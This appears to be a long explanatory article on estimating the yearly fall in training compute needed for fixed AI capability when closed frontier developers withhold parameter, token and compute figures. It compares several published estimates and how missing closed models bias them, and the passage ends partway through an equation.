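# Estimating algorithmic progress without data on closed frontier models

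## What an efficiency estimate needs and what closed developers withhold

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability. It matters for forecasting because developers can improve their models by using computation more efficiently as well as by buying more of it. It also matters for competition and safety because it affects how soon a developer with a smaller budget can repeat what a richer one has done. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large database of AI models, estimates that the computation needed falls several-fold each year, with very wide error bars.

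Most estimates of algorithmic progress rely on academic models and on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The strongest systems are mostly closed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer theirs through a product or a programming interface and disclose few details of the training, so it is unclear whether efficiency at the leading closed developers improves faster or slower than the public models suggest. Closed developers may have unpublished methods that put them ahead of anything in the public record. But open models can also learn from the outputs of closed ones, which would make progress look faster in the public record than it is at the frontier.

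### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In a dense model every parameter takes part in processing every token. That costs about two operations per parameter and token to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Hence the usual rule:

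training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's 2024 technical report on its open-weight Llama 3 models lists 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens for the largest, Llama 3.1 405B. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the total Meta reports.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. For these models, the rule uses the number of active parameters instead of the total. The rule also fits pre-training, the long first stage on a large body of text, much better than it fits the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the graded results. According to Epoch AI, developers publish too little about compute in that later stage for anyone to work out a trend.

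The figure covers only the final run, not experiments or failed attempts, which can account for most of the cost. IBM put the cost of its small Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, of which $2 million went to the final pre-training run.

### Efficiency as a number

Suppose that training a model to a given benchmark score takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in January 2024 and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year later. The annual efficiency factor is then 4×. If the same reduction had taken two years, the factor would be the square root of four, or 2×. In general, the factor is the ratio of the old compute to the new, raised to the power of one over the number of years between them.

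Effective compute expresses the same gain as the amount of compute the older methods would have needed. A developer who uses the full 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the newer methods in January 2025 gets a result that would have taken 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the previous year's methods, so its effective compute, measured against the 2024 baseline, is 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Growth in effective compute is therefore growth in actual compute multiplied by the efficiency factor. If a closed developer's effective compute grows twelvefold in a year, it may have used four times the compute with methods three times as efficient, or twice the compute with methods six times as efficient. When the developer keeps its compute secret, outsiders may not be able to tell which happened, because the resulting models could look the same.

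The definition counts better data as well as better algorithms as "algorithmic" progress, and Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for most of it. Using a single efficiency factor also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which is doubtful. Epoch AI describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If gains keep growing with scale, a factor measured on small public models understates how much compute the same methods save in large closed ones. But the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly forty million times less than Llama 3.1 405B used, so this extrapolation is tentative.

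### Catching up and moving the frontier

The phrase "efficiency improved threefold" can mean two things. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the amount by which better methods raise the highest capability reachable with a given amount of compute.

In the simplest model, capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and a better method shifts the whole line to the left. The shift reduces the compute needed for every existing capability and raises, by a corresponding amount, the capability that the largest compute budget can reach, so the two gains are equivalent. The model fails when a method produces the first gain without the second.

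Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the clearest case. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT for about 3% of its training compute. This saving of at least thirty-fold was possible only because BERT had already been trained, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. Epoch AI notes that if the largest model trained so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed to copy its capabilities but doesn't make greater capabilities achievable at 10²⁵ FLOP.

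Only catch-up progress can be observed directly, by comparing the compute of an earlier and a later model with about the same capability. Measuring frontier progress, meaning how much of a new flagship's lead comes from better methods, requires knowing how last year's methods would have done with this year's budget. Nobody has trained that model, so observational data cannot show this. A developer could train it, but at full scale it would be paying for a flagship it expected to be inferior.

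Comparing models trained with equal compute only partly avoids this problem. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does much better than GPT-3 from 2020 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with about the same training compute. But larger models had passed gpt-oss-20b's score well before 2025. The comparison shows that matching earlier models' performance now takes less training compute. It doesn't show how much the methods developed over those five years improved the most capable models.

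### The three inputs, for a current closed model

According to Epoch AI, an observational estimate needs the training compute, a measure of capability and the release date for every model in its data. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, illustrates how much of this information is available for a recent closed flagship. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the capability scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the accompanying safety document, has a short section on training. OpenAI also published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), as European Union law requires. The size of the hardware comes from OpenAI's statements at launch, reported by Axios (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

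| What an estimate needs | Public for GPT-6 Astra | Absent from the card and the summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release date | 3 September 2026 | When training ended |
| Capability | More than thirty benchmark scores | |
| Compute: parameters | Nothing | Total and active parameters |
| Compute: tokens | "More than 10 trillion" tokens of text | The actual number |
| Compute: hardware | More than 100,000 GPUs | Length of the run, share of the chips' speed in use |

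The token figure gives only a minimum, because OpenAI ticked the top of the EU form's three bands for text, which has no upper limit. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, would fall in the same band, and so would a model trained on ten times as much text. The band also excludes images, audio and video, and it covers the size of the dataset, not how many times the model went through it. Estimating compute from tokens also requires a parameter count, which is missing. Compute could instead be estimated from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, but that requires guessing everything in the last cell of the table.

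Even an exact count of the computation in Astra's own training run would miss some of the computation behind its abilities. OpenAI states that it made synthetic training data for Astra with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, among other models, so part of what Astra can do rests on computation used for its predecessors. The same objection applies to distilled open models, but it is probably weaker for Astra, because a flagship that outperforms its teacher models cannot have got all its abilities from them.

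Closed developers publish capability scores more freely than any other input to an efficiency estimate, but the measured improvement between two models can depend heavily on the test. OpenAI reports 64.6% for Astra on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing tasks, against 22.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, Astra scores 61.2 and Sol 60.9. Scores near a test's maximum also set only a lower bound on ability, as with Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's scores are the best at any setting of reasoning effort, so they reflect computation spent on answering as well as on training.

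The date is the least serious problem, though a release date only approximates when the methods existed. Some of Astra's training data is from as late as August 2026, so the gap was short in this case. A developer that holds back a finished model for months will appear to make slower progress than it does.

Compute is the most important input. Suppose two models of equal capability are released a year apart and the true efficiency factor is 3× per year. If an outsider's figure for the later model's compute may be off by a factor of three either way, the measured rate can be anywhere from 1× (no progress) to 9×. If the models are released three years apart, the same error gives a range of about 2× to 4× per year. Bad compute figures therefore do fairly little harm to estimates from a long series of models, but they make estimates of the past year's progress at the frontier unreliable.

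### The disclosure record

Astra is not unusual. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey that draws on Epoch AI's database, finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Of 95 notable models from 2025, 80 were released without their training code and four had code under an open-source licence. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI warns that this probably understates the real growth, because the series no longer includes the largest models. An efficiency estimate that uses only reported figures could be skewed in the same way.

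The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The decline is less well measured than these averages suggest, because the team replaced 55 of the indicators, altered 36 and kept nine unchanged, partly to make the Index more demanding, and four of the 13 companies were new to it. The share of companies that agreed to submit their own reports also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The reports that the team had to write itself scored about half as high.

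Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower in the second, but they too were scored on the new indicators. Better evidence of declining disclosure comes from specific facts that a company stopped disclosing. AI21 Labs disclosed 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute and a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024, but neither figure for its newer model in 2025. OpenAI named its compute provider in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta lost a point because it no longer stated how many chips it used, but it gave 7.38 million chip-hours instead, which is more useful for estimating compute than a chip count without a duration.

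Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells models to businesses, disclosed the compute used in their final training runs. Google satisfied one of the nine compute indicators, and OpenAI and Anthropic satisfied none. Wan and colleagues add that the developers who reveal least are those whose models probably used the most compute, going by Epoch AI's estimates. The public sample is therefore missing the largest training runs, and adding more small models would not fix that.

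Open weights do not guarantee disclosure either. DeepSeek and Alibaba, the two Chinese developers in the Index, scored 32 and 26 although both release their models' weights, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out. But these scores understate how much is available for measuring efficiency, because most of the 100 indicators concern matters such as usage policies and risk. Anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta all disclosed the size of their training data. That is enough to estimate pre-training compute roughly by the rule of six, even where the developer never states a total. This largely explains why studies of algorithmic progress rely so heavily on these companies' models.

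### Why developers withhold the figures

Anthropic said that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators is proprietary and that it withholds it to protect "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google told the Index that a FLOP total together with a parameter count could give competitors an idea of its approach and might help bad actors reverse-engineer it. Competitors could indeed learn something from these two figures, because dividing a dense model's compute by six times its parameter count gives the number of training tokens, which shows how the developer balanced model size against data.

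The argument is weaker against publishing only the FLOP total, which would reveal neither factor but would still supply the input that efficiency studies most lack. The total would, however, reveal the scale of the investment, and Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may regard compute itself as a core competitive advantage. They also cite copyright lawsuits as a reason companies don't disclose their training data. The company Writer discloses its compute although its flagship model is closed, so developers can publish compute figures without opening their models.

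## How estimates from public models work and which models they leave out

Policy documents from 2026 give very different figures for the annual efficiency factor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at roughly 2× to 6×. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3× to 60×. The gap matters if governments plan to monitor every training run above some amount of compute. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. After three years at 3× per year, it would take 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which would occupy several hundred current data-centre chips for a month. At 60× per year, it would take 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one such chip could perform in a day or two.

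Both ranges come from observational studies, which compare already released models by compute, capability and date. The studies calculate a rate of progress from this comparison in different ways, so they leave out closed models at different steps.

### Fitting a scaling law to published models

The narrower range matches the original result of *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They measured capability by perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts the next token of a text. Researchers had reported perplexity on the same three collections of text for years, so the team could compare models from 2012 to 2023.

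The logarithm of perplexity is the model's loss. Earlier work had found that loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the equation to real models. To account for progress over time, the team assumed that each parameter and each token becomes more effective by a constant percentage every year. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so multiplying the two yearly gains gives the annual efficiency factor.

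This method gives a halving time of 8.4 months for the compute needed to reach a given perplexity, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7× per year (interval 1.8× to 6.3×), which later authors usually round to 3×. Ho has since recalculated the interval with updated data and got 1.5× to 64×, around the same central estimate. Results in the original paper already suggested that the first interval was too narrow. The team tried about 90 versions of the equation, and when it pooled the ten that predicted best, the halving time could be as short as 1.5 months, or 256× per year. The 2× to 6× range that policymakers still read is therefore much narrower than the data justify.

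The equation requires each model's perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training data size. The team gathered more than 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers, but only about 231 had all four. It then kept at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 more.

The analysis covers OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher, even though their weights are closed, because both companies had published the parameter counts and the amount of training data. GPT-4 could not qualify because OpenAI published neither figure. Calculating a model's perplexity also requires the probability it gave to each word of the test text, but a chat product returns only the finished answer.

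The models that qualified are very different from current flagship models. More than half were not Transformers, and most of those were recurrent networks such as the LSTM. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, while Llama 3.1 405B used 3,800 times the upper figure.

Better methods and bigger budgets are also hard to separate in this sample because they arrived together. The fitted rate implies that better algorithms alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, but no pair of models in the data shows a reduction of even 10,000. The rate could still be right, since observing such a reduction would require someone to have trained an enormous model with 2014 methods. The equation also assumes that all developers' methods are equally good at any given date. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational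 Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption can distort the result.

Finally, the study covers only pre-training. Epoch AI acknowledged in its summary that improvements made after pre-training are another key driver of performance. Those improvements have become much more important since 2023, and perplexity is a poor measure of them.

### A slope from twelve Llama models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) replaces perplexity with a single capability score, which is also the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models approach full marks, so the paper fits one scale to 38 benchmarks and 179 models, using the benchmarks that models had in common to link old models to new ones. On this scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, 2.65.

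Closed models are easy to include up to this point, because anyone who can use a model can test it. The difficulty starts when compute comes in. Ho and colleagues assume that

C = k ln F + b

where C is the capability score, F is training compute and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope k is the gain in capability from more compute. The remainder, b, stands for the quality of the algorithms and data.

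Take two models with the same C, the later one having the higher b. Setting their equations equal gives

F(earlier) / F(later) = exp(Δb / k)

where Δb is the difference in b. If b rises by Δb in a year, this ratio is the annual efficiency factor. Ho and colleagues found k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, and exp(0.297 / 0.168) is about 5.9, which they report as 6× per year.

A value of 0.168 for k means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's score, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The result depends heavily on k, which is difficult to measure. Fitting one line through all models would overstate the effect of compute, because later models tend to have better methods as well as more compute. The team instead needed a family of models that one developer had trained in several sizes with the same algorithms and data. The compute of each size had to be known,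 each size had to have enough benchmark scores, and none could be a distilled copy of a larger model.

Only Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families qualified, with four models each. The 0.168 figure is the average over these twelve models.

Closed developers also sell models in several sizes, but they don't publish the compute for each size and often don't disclose whether the small models were distilled from the large ones, so none of these models contributes to the slope, k. Ho and colleagues then use Meta's slope to calculate b for every model that has a compute estimate, whoever built it, and take the trend in b among the models that led in capability when they were released. A closed model is included in this second step only if someone outside the company has estimated its compute.

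The three families do not agree with each other:

| Family used for k | k | Rise in b per year | Annual efficiency factor (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) |

A lower k raises the estimate in two ways. Compute accounts for less of each year's improvement, so b has to rise faster, and matching a given rise in b would take more compute. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 has such a low slope. They trust that slope less than the others but had no strong reason to leave it out. Llama 3.1 is the newest of the three families and includes the largest model, so it may not be the worst guide to a closed flagship.

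Knowing a closed developer's compute would therefore not be enough to determine its rate of progress. Suppose its best model gains exactly 0.5 points in a year while its training compute grows exactly fourfold. Compute explains 0.28 points of the gain with Llama 2's slope, which gives an efficiency factor of 3×, but only 0.17 points with Llama 3.1's slope, which gives a factor of 16×. Outsiders would also need the developer's own slope, which they could get only if it published the compute and scores of several models trained in the same way. There is little reason to expect Meta's slope to fit every developer, since *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found differences of up to 61× between developers in the compute needed for the same capability.

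Ho and colleagues tried several other choices on much the same data:

- Keeping distilled models in the sample brings in a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and gives about 5× per year.
- Estimating k from all models with known compute gives k = 0.22 and only 2.7× per year. This is probably too low, for the reason given above.
- An ordinary regression of capability on compute and release date gives 20×, with an interval of 7× to 40×.
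- Following the models with the highest b at each date, instead of those with the highest capability, gives about 9×.

The regression doesn't require model families, but it is still hard to separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods when both grow together. None of these variants is clearly right, and their central estimates differ by a factor of seven.

The main analysis excludes distilled models, but it isn't always clear which models were distilled. Ho and colleagues think OpenAI may have partly distilled o3, one of its leading models of 2025, from GPT-4.5. If so, o3 looks more efficient than it was. Many recent models also learned from synthetic data, in amounts that their developers don't report.

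### The least compute at each level

One method avoids k by picking a capability level and tracking over time the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. As a check, Ho and colleagues did this for ten narrow bands of capability and got estimates from 2× to 400× per year, with a median of 10×. They considered the method unreliable and put it in an appendix.

Aaron Scher used the direct comparison as the main method of an analysis in late 2025, which Epoch AI includes in its survey of estimates. Scher took the compute figures from Epoch AI's database and the capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averaged ten benchmarks at the time. Scher objected that twelve Llama models are not a better basis for an estimate than the dozens available for the direct comparison.

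For each level on the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher listed the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date to estimate how fast the compute needed for that level fell. The median across levels was 16× per year. A weighted mean, which favours the levels with better data, was 57× per year, the source of the 60× figure. Scher chose the weights by judgement and gave no weight to levels of 50 and above, where almost no models were left to fit.

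The individual levels show how fragile the lines are:

| Index level | Models at or above the level | Models that set the line | Annual efficiency factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 51 or more | 8 | 9× |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 2× |

The line for level 45 covers less than seven months, from February to September 2025, and extrapolating such a steep drop to a full year gives an absurd number. Ho and colleagues give a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is an improvement of 5¹², or 244 million times, per year. More likely, xAI used a great deal of compute on a model that other developers could have made with less.

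Scher's main analysis is more likely to exclude closed models than open ones. It uses only compute estimates that Epoch AI grades "Confident" or "Likely", and those grades depend on how much a developer has disclosed. The filter is sensible because the method picks out the lowest compute figure at each level, so one figure that is far too low can determine the whole trend line. Early versions of the analysis gave about 200× per year because of a few such errors.

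GPT-3.5 Turbo, the OpenAI model from November 2022, scores 8.3 on the index but has no compute estimate. The starting point for levels 5, 10, 15 and 20 is therefore GPT-4, which scores 21.5. This treats GPT-4's compute as the least anyone had used to reach a score of 5. Missing models can also matter near the top. Scher points out that OpenAI's o1 reached the level of xAI's Grok 3 first, and might have replaced Grok 3 at the start of one line if o1's compute were known.

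A stricter filter makes the problem worse. If only "Confident" estimates count, the line for level 20 starts on 23 July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, instead of in March 2023 with GPT-4, and the rate for that level rises from 9× to 40× per year. The filter also removes other models, so the loss of GPT-4 may not explain the whole increase. The overall result barely changes, with a median of 13× and a weighted mean of 47×, partly because rises at some levels cancel falls at others.

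Scher checked the trend against two of Alibaba's open-weight models. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, plus 10% for later training, this took 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months later and did better on the benchmarks, though its training took only 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is an elevenfold reduction in compute, or about 47× per year. At the trend's rate of 57× per year, an elevenfold reduction should take 7.1 months, so the pair fits the trend well.

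This is useful evidence that catch-up progress can be very fast, because both compute figures are based on published sizes and token counts. But it covers only one pair of models, which Scher picked partly because both used close to the lowest compute for their capability. The newer model also reasons at length before it answers, producing about 60 million tokens to complete the index compared with 8.5 million for the older one, so some of its advantage came from computation after training. Both models also come from the same open developer, so the comparison cannot show how fast OpenAI or Anthropic improves.

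Scher keeps distilled models in the sample, reasoning that anyone who wants to copy an existing capability will use existing models. That is right for catch-up progress, which Scher set out to measure. But distillation contributes much less to frontier progress, so it would be wrong to multiply a closed developer's compute by 16 or 57 each year to get its effective compute. Scher's overall estimate for catch-up progress is 20× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

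### Closed results with an open slope

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) comes closest to measuring the closed frontier directly. It uses the time horizon, developed by the evaluation organisation METR, to measure capability. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. METR can measure it for any model it can run, including closed ones.

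Their method resembles the one with k and b. They estimate how fast the time horizon grows, divide by the slope that links it to compute, and subtract the growth in compute:

growth of efficiency = (growth of time horizon / slope) − growth of compute

METR found that time horizons doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is 3.3× per year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a slope of about 0.45 between log time horizon and log effective compute, so growth that fast would require effective compute to rise nearly fourteenfold a year. If actual compute grew about fourfold a year, algorithmic progress must account for the remaining 3.5×, which matches their estimate of about 3.5× per year (95% interval 2× to 37×).

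Both growth rates come from the non-Chinese models in METR's data for which Epoch AI has a compute estimate. This excludes closed models without such an estimate, even though METR has measured their time horizons. The slope comes entirely from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, so it includes no closed models.

Whitfill and colleagues also noted that Llama may be a poor stand-in for closed developers' models, because Meta trained the 8-billion, 70-billion and 405-billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text, increasing only the number of parameters. Developers of the models in METR's data have probably increased text and parameters together, which makes better use of additional compute. Whitfill and colleagues tried to correct for this by replacing each model's actual compute with the least that could have reached the same loss. The points then fell closer to a straight line, but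 they still came from only two model families, and the researchers advise caution about applying the result more widely.

### How far the estimates agree

| Study | Period | Annual efficiency factor | Treatment of closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | About 3× (later interval 1.5× to 64×) | Included only with a known parameter count, data size and perplexity |
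| Ho and colleagues | Up to late 2025 | 6× (4× to 20× by Llama family) | Included in the trend if they have a compute estimate; absent from the slope |
| Scher | March 2023 to September 2025 | Median 16×, weighted mean 57× | Included only with a "Confident" or "Likely" compute estimate |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | 3.5× (2× to 37×) | Included in both growth rates if they have a compute estimate; absent from the slope |

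Anson Ho reviewed these estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess for algorithmic progress, counting all training compute including post-training, was 10× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and said that his numbers might change from day to day.

He believes the rate is at least several times per year mainly because different methods all give a rate that high. He also cites rates of progress in computer vision and figures from people at the leading companies. When he combines the comparison of GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b with how MMLU scores rise with compute, the result suggests 2× to 5× per year.

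None of the studies fully captures post-training, which is a reason to raise the guess. Ho cites his earlier work, which found that the first reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to about ten times the compute on some science and mathematics benchmarks. One reason to lower the guess is that some developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which raises scores faster than useful ability. Ho thinks this effect is fairly small, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

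The agreement between methods is weaker support than Ho suggests, because the studies share much of their data. All three estimates from 2025 use compute figures from Epoch AI. Two of them take a slope partly or wholly from Llama models, and both include Llama 3.1. An error in those figures, or something peculiar about how Meta trains its models, would affect several estimates at once. The studies still make a rate of 1× (no progress) very hard to believe for open models. They help much less in choosing between 3× and 20× for a closed developer, because nobody has measured the slope for one.

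## How missing closed models can raise or lower the measured rate

A closed developer can be far more efficient than every open one and still improve at the same rate, because the rates differ only when the size of its lead changes. Suppose an open developer needs eight times as much compute as a closed one to reach a given capability, and also needed eight times as much a year ago. Both have cut their compute by the same factor over the year, so a study of only the open developer would also give the correct rate for the closed one.

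Call the lead G: the compute that open developers need for a given capability, divided by the compute that closed developers need. If g is the logarithm of G, then

log(closed factor) = log(open factor) + yearly change in g

In multiples, the closed factor is the open factor times the yearly growth of the lead. Here is what a public rate of 3× per year implies for three histories of the lead:

| Lead at the start | Lead two years later | Growth of the lead per year | Rate at the closed frontier |
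| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | 8× | 2× | 6× |
| 8× | 8× | 1× | 3× |
| 8× | 2× | 0.5× | 1.5× |

The same arithmetic applies to competition between rich and poor developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a new technique doesn't narrow a tenfold gap in compute if it helps both equally.

The rates can differ more over a short period than a long one. If closed developers go from no lead to a 100× lead in two years, their efficiency is multiplied each year by 10 times as much as that of open developers. If this takes ten years, the difference is only 1.6 times per year. Closed developers could therefore have improved much faster than open ones for a year or two, but not for a whole decade unless their lead is now enormous. The lead is also limited in how fast it can shrink, because developers rarely forget methods that work. If efficiency at the closed frontier never falls,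 the lead can't shrink faster than open developers improve.

The efficiency lead of closed models probably rises and falls. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading developer jumps ahead with a new line of research, such as reasoning, and the others then work out what it did and catch up. That gap is in capability, which also reflects compute, but the efficiency gap may well follow a similar pattern. Suppose the efficiency lead grows from 2× to 6× in one year and falls back to 2× in the next. If the efficiency of public models improves by a steady 3× a year, efficiency at the closed frontier improves by 9× in the first year and not at all in the second. Over the whole cycle the closed rate is also 3× a year, so a study of several years could be about right where a study of one year is badly wrong.

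The reasoning so far assumes a purely open public sample, but the sample contains some closed models, and a change in the mix can distort the measured rate even when the closed lead is constant. Suppose closed developers have a steady 4× lead in efficiency and everyone improves 3× per year. A study starts with a closed model whose developer published its compute. Two years later that developer publishes nothing, so the newest model in the study is an open one. Open methods have become nine times as efficient, but the starting model was four times ahead of them, so the measured gain is 9/4 over two years, or 1.5× per year. Closed developers have disclosed less since OpenAI and DeepMind published the sizes of GPT-3 and Gopher. The effect on *Algorithmic progress in language models* is probably small, because those two were among well over a hundred models. The distortion can be larger for methods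 that depend on a handful of leading models.

### When the first model at a level is missing

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) tracks the least compute anyone has used to reach each level of capability, so a single missing model can change the whole trend line for a level. At level 10 of the capability index, where only three models determine the line, leaving out one of them gives estimates from 1.2× to ten million times per year, depending on which is omitted. At level 20, with eight models, the range is 8× to 33×.

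The clearest case involving a closed model is level 45. Its line starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025 and falls by 4.48 orders of magnitude per year, the implausible 30,000× in Scher's results. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week after Grok 3 with roughly a tenth of the compute, according to outside estimates. Nobody thinks the field made a tenfold advance in that week. Without Grok 3, the slope is about 3.5 orders of magnitude per year, or some 3,000×, which is ten times lower but still too high to believe.

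Scher thinks OpenAI's o1, the earlier model missing from this line, plausibly used less compute than Grok 3. If so, Grok 3 never held the record for least compute, and the true line starts earlier, with less compute, and falls more slowly. Leaving out o1 would then have made the measured rate of progress too high.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the analysis with Scher and agreed that starting a line with a model like Grok 3 is a problem. But he would usually expect missing closed models to bias the estimate downwards. He didn't explain why, but the most likely reason is that closed developers also make the most efficient models at later dates, so estimates from public data understate how far the compute requirement has fallen.

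Both can be right, depending on where the missing model belongs in the series. In this made-up example, compute is in units of 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Models in the record | Least compute, January 2025 | Least compute, January 2026 | Annual efficiency factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public models only | 40 | 4 | 10× |
| Plus an efficient closed model at the start | 12 | 4 | 3× |
| Plus an efficient closed model at the end | 40 | 1 | 40× |
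| Plus both | 12 | 1 | 12× |

Scher's worry about o1 corresponds to the row that gives 3×, and Shah's expectation to the row that gives 40×. Including both closed models cancels most of the error. The remaining error comes from the lead growing from 3.3× to 4×, which turns 10× into 12×.

It is hard to say which row applies to level 45. Grok 3 probably makes the start of the line too high. But the line ends in September 2025, when closed developers were selling small models whose training compute outsiders didn't know, and one of these may have reached level 45 with less training compute than any model Scher could include.

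Shah at first suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving Scher's overall result, since both have a reputation for making up for weak methods with a lot of compute. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× per year and the median stayed at 16×. Shah withdrew the claim, though he thought the drop in the mean was large for so few models. He had also suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with models like Grok and Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude and Gemini. That would be more informative than one combined rate, but the second rate requires compute data that the developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini withhold.

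The dispute had little effect on Scher's and Shah's forecasts. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match a leading DeepSeek model would fall about 20× in the following year, and Shah predicted about 13×.

### When a study treats all developers as equally good

A regression on many models is less sensitive to any single one, but *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill objects that, taken literally, this rules out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in 2025, or xAI having better ones than academic researchers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* supports the objection, reporting differences of up to 61× between developers. Anson Ho, the first paper's lead author, has since written for Epoch AI that the assumption is "clearly false".

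Developers decide how much compute to use partly by how well their methods work in small trials. This links differences between developers to compute, which distorts the estimate. Differences unrelated to compute would do little to distort it.

Suppose that ten times the compute adds 10 points on some test, and that better methods also add 10 points each year. The true annual efficiency factor is then 10×. One of two developers always uses ten times as much compute as the other and also has better methods, which add 2 points, so its model scores 12 points higher. A regression that assumes equal methods attributes the whole gap to compute, at 12 points for each tenfold increase. The next year, both developers use ten times as much compute as before and score 20 points higher. The regression now attributes 12 of the 20 points to compute and 8 to progress, so it estimates an annual efficiency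 factor of 10^(8/12), or about 4.6×.

If the smaller spender has the better methods instead, the gap between the two models is 8 points, so compute seems to matter less. That leaves 12 points of the year's gain to attribute to algorithmic progress, which gives an estimate of 10^(12/8), or 32×, although the true rate is 10× in both cases.

Whitfill's derivation concerns training data, but the same reasoning applies to parameters. In simplified form, the model's loss L depends on its training tokens D and the year Y:

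ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year (Y − Y₀) − β ε

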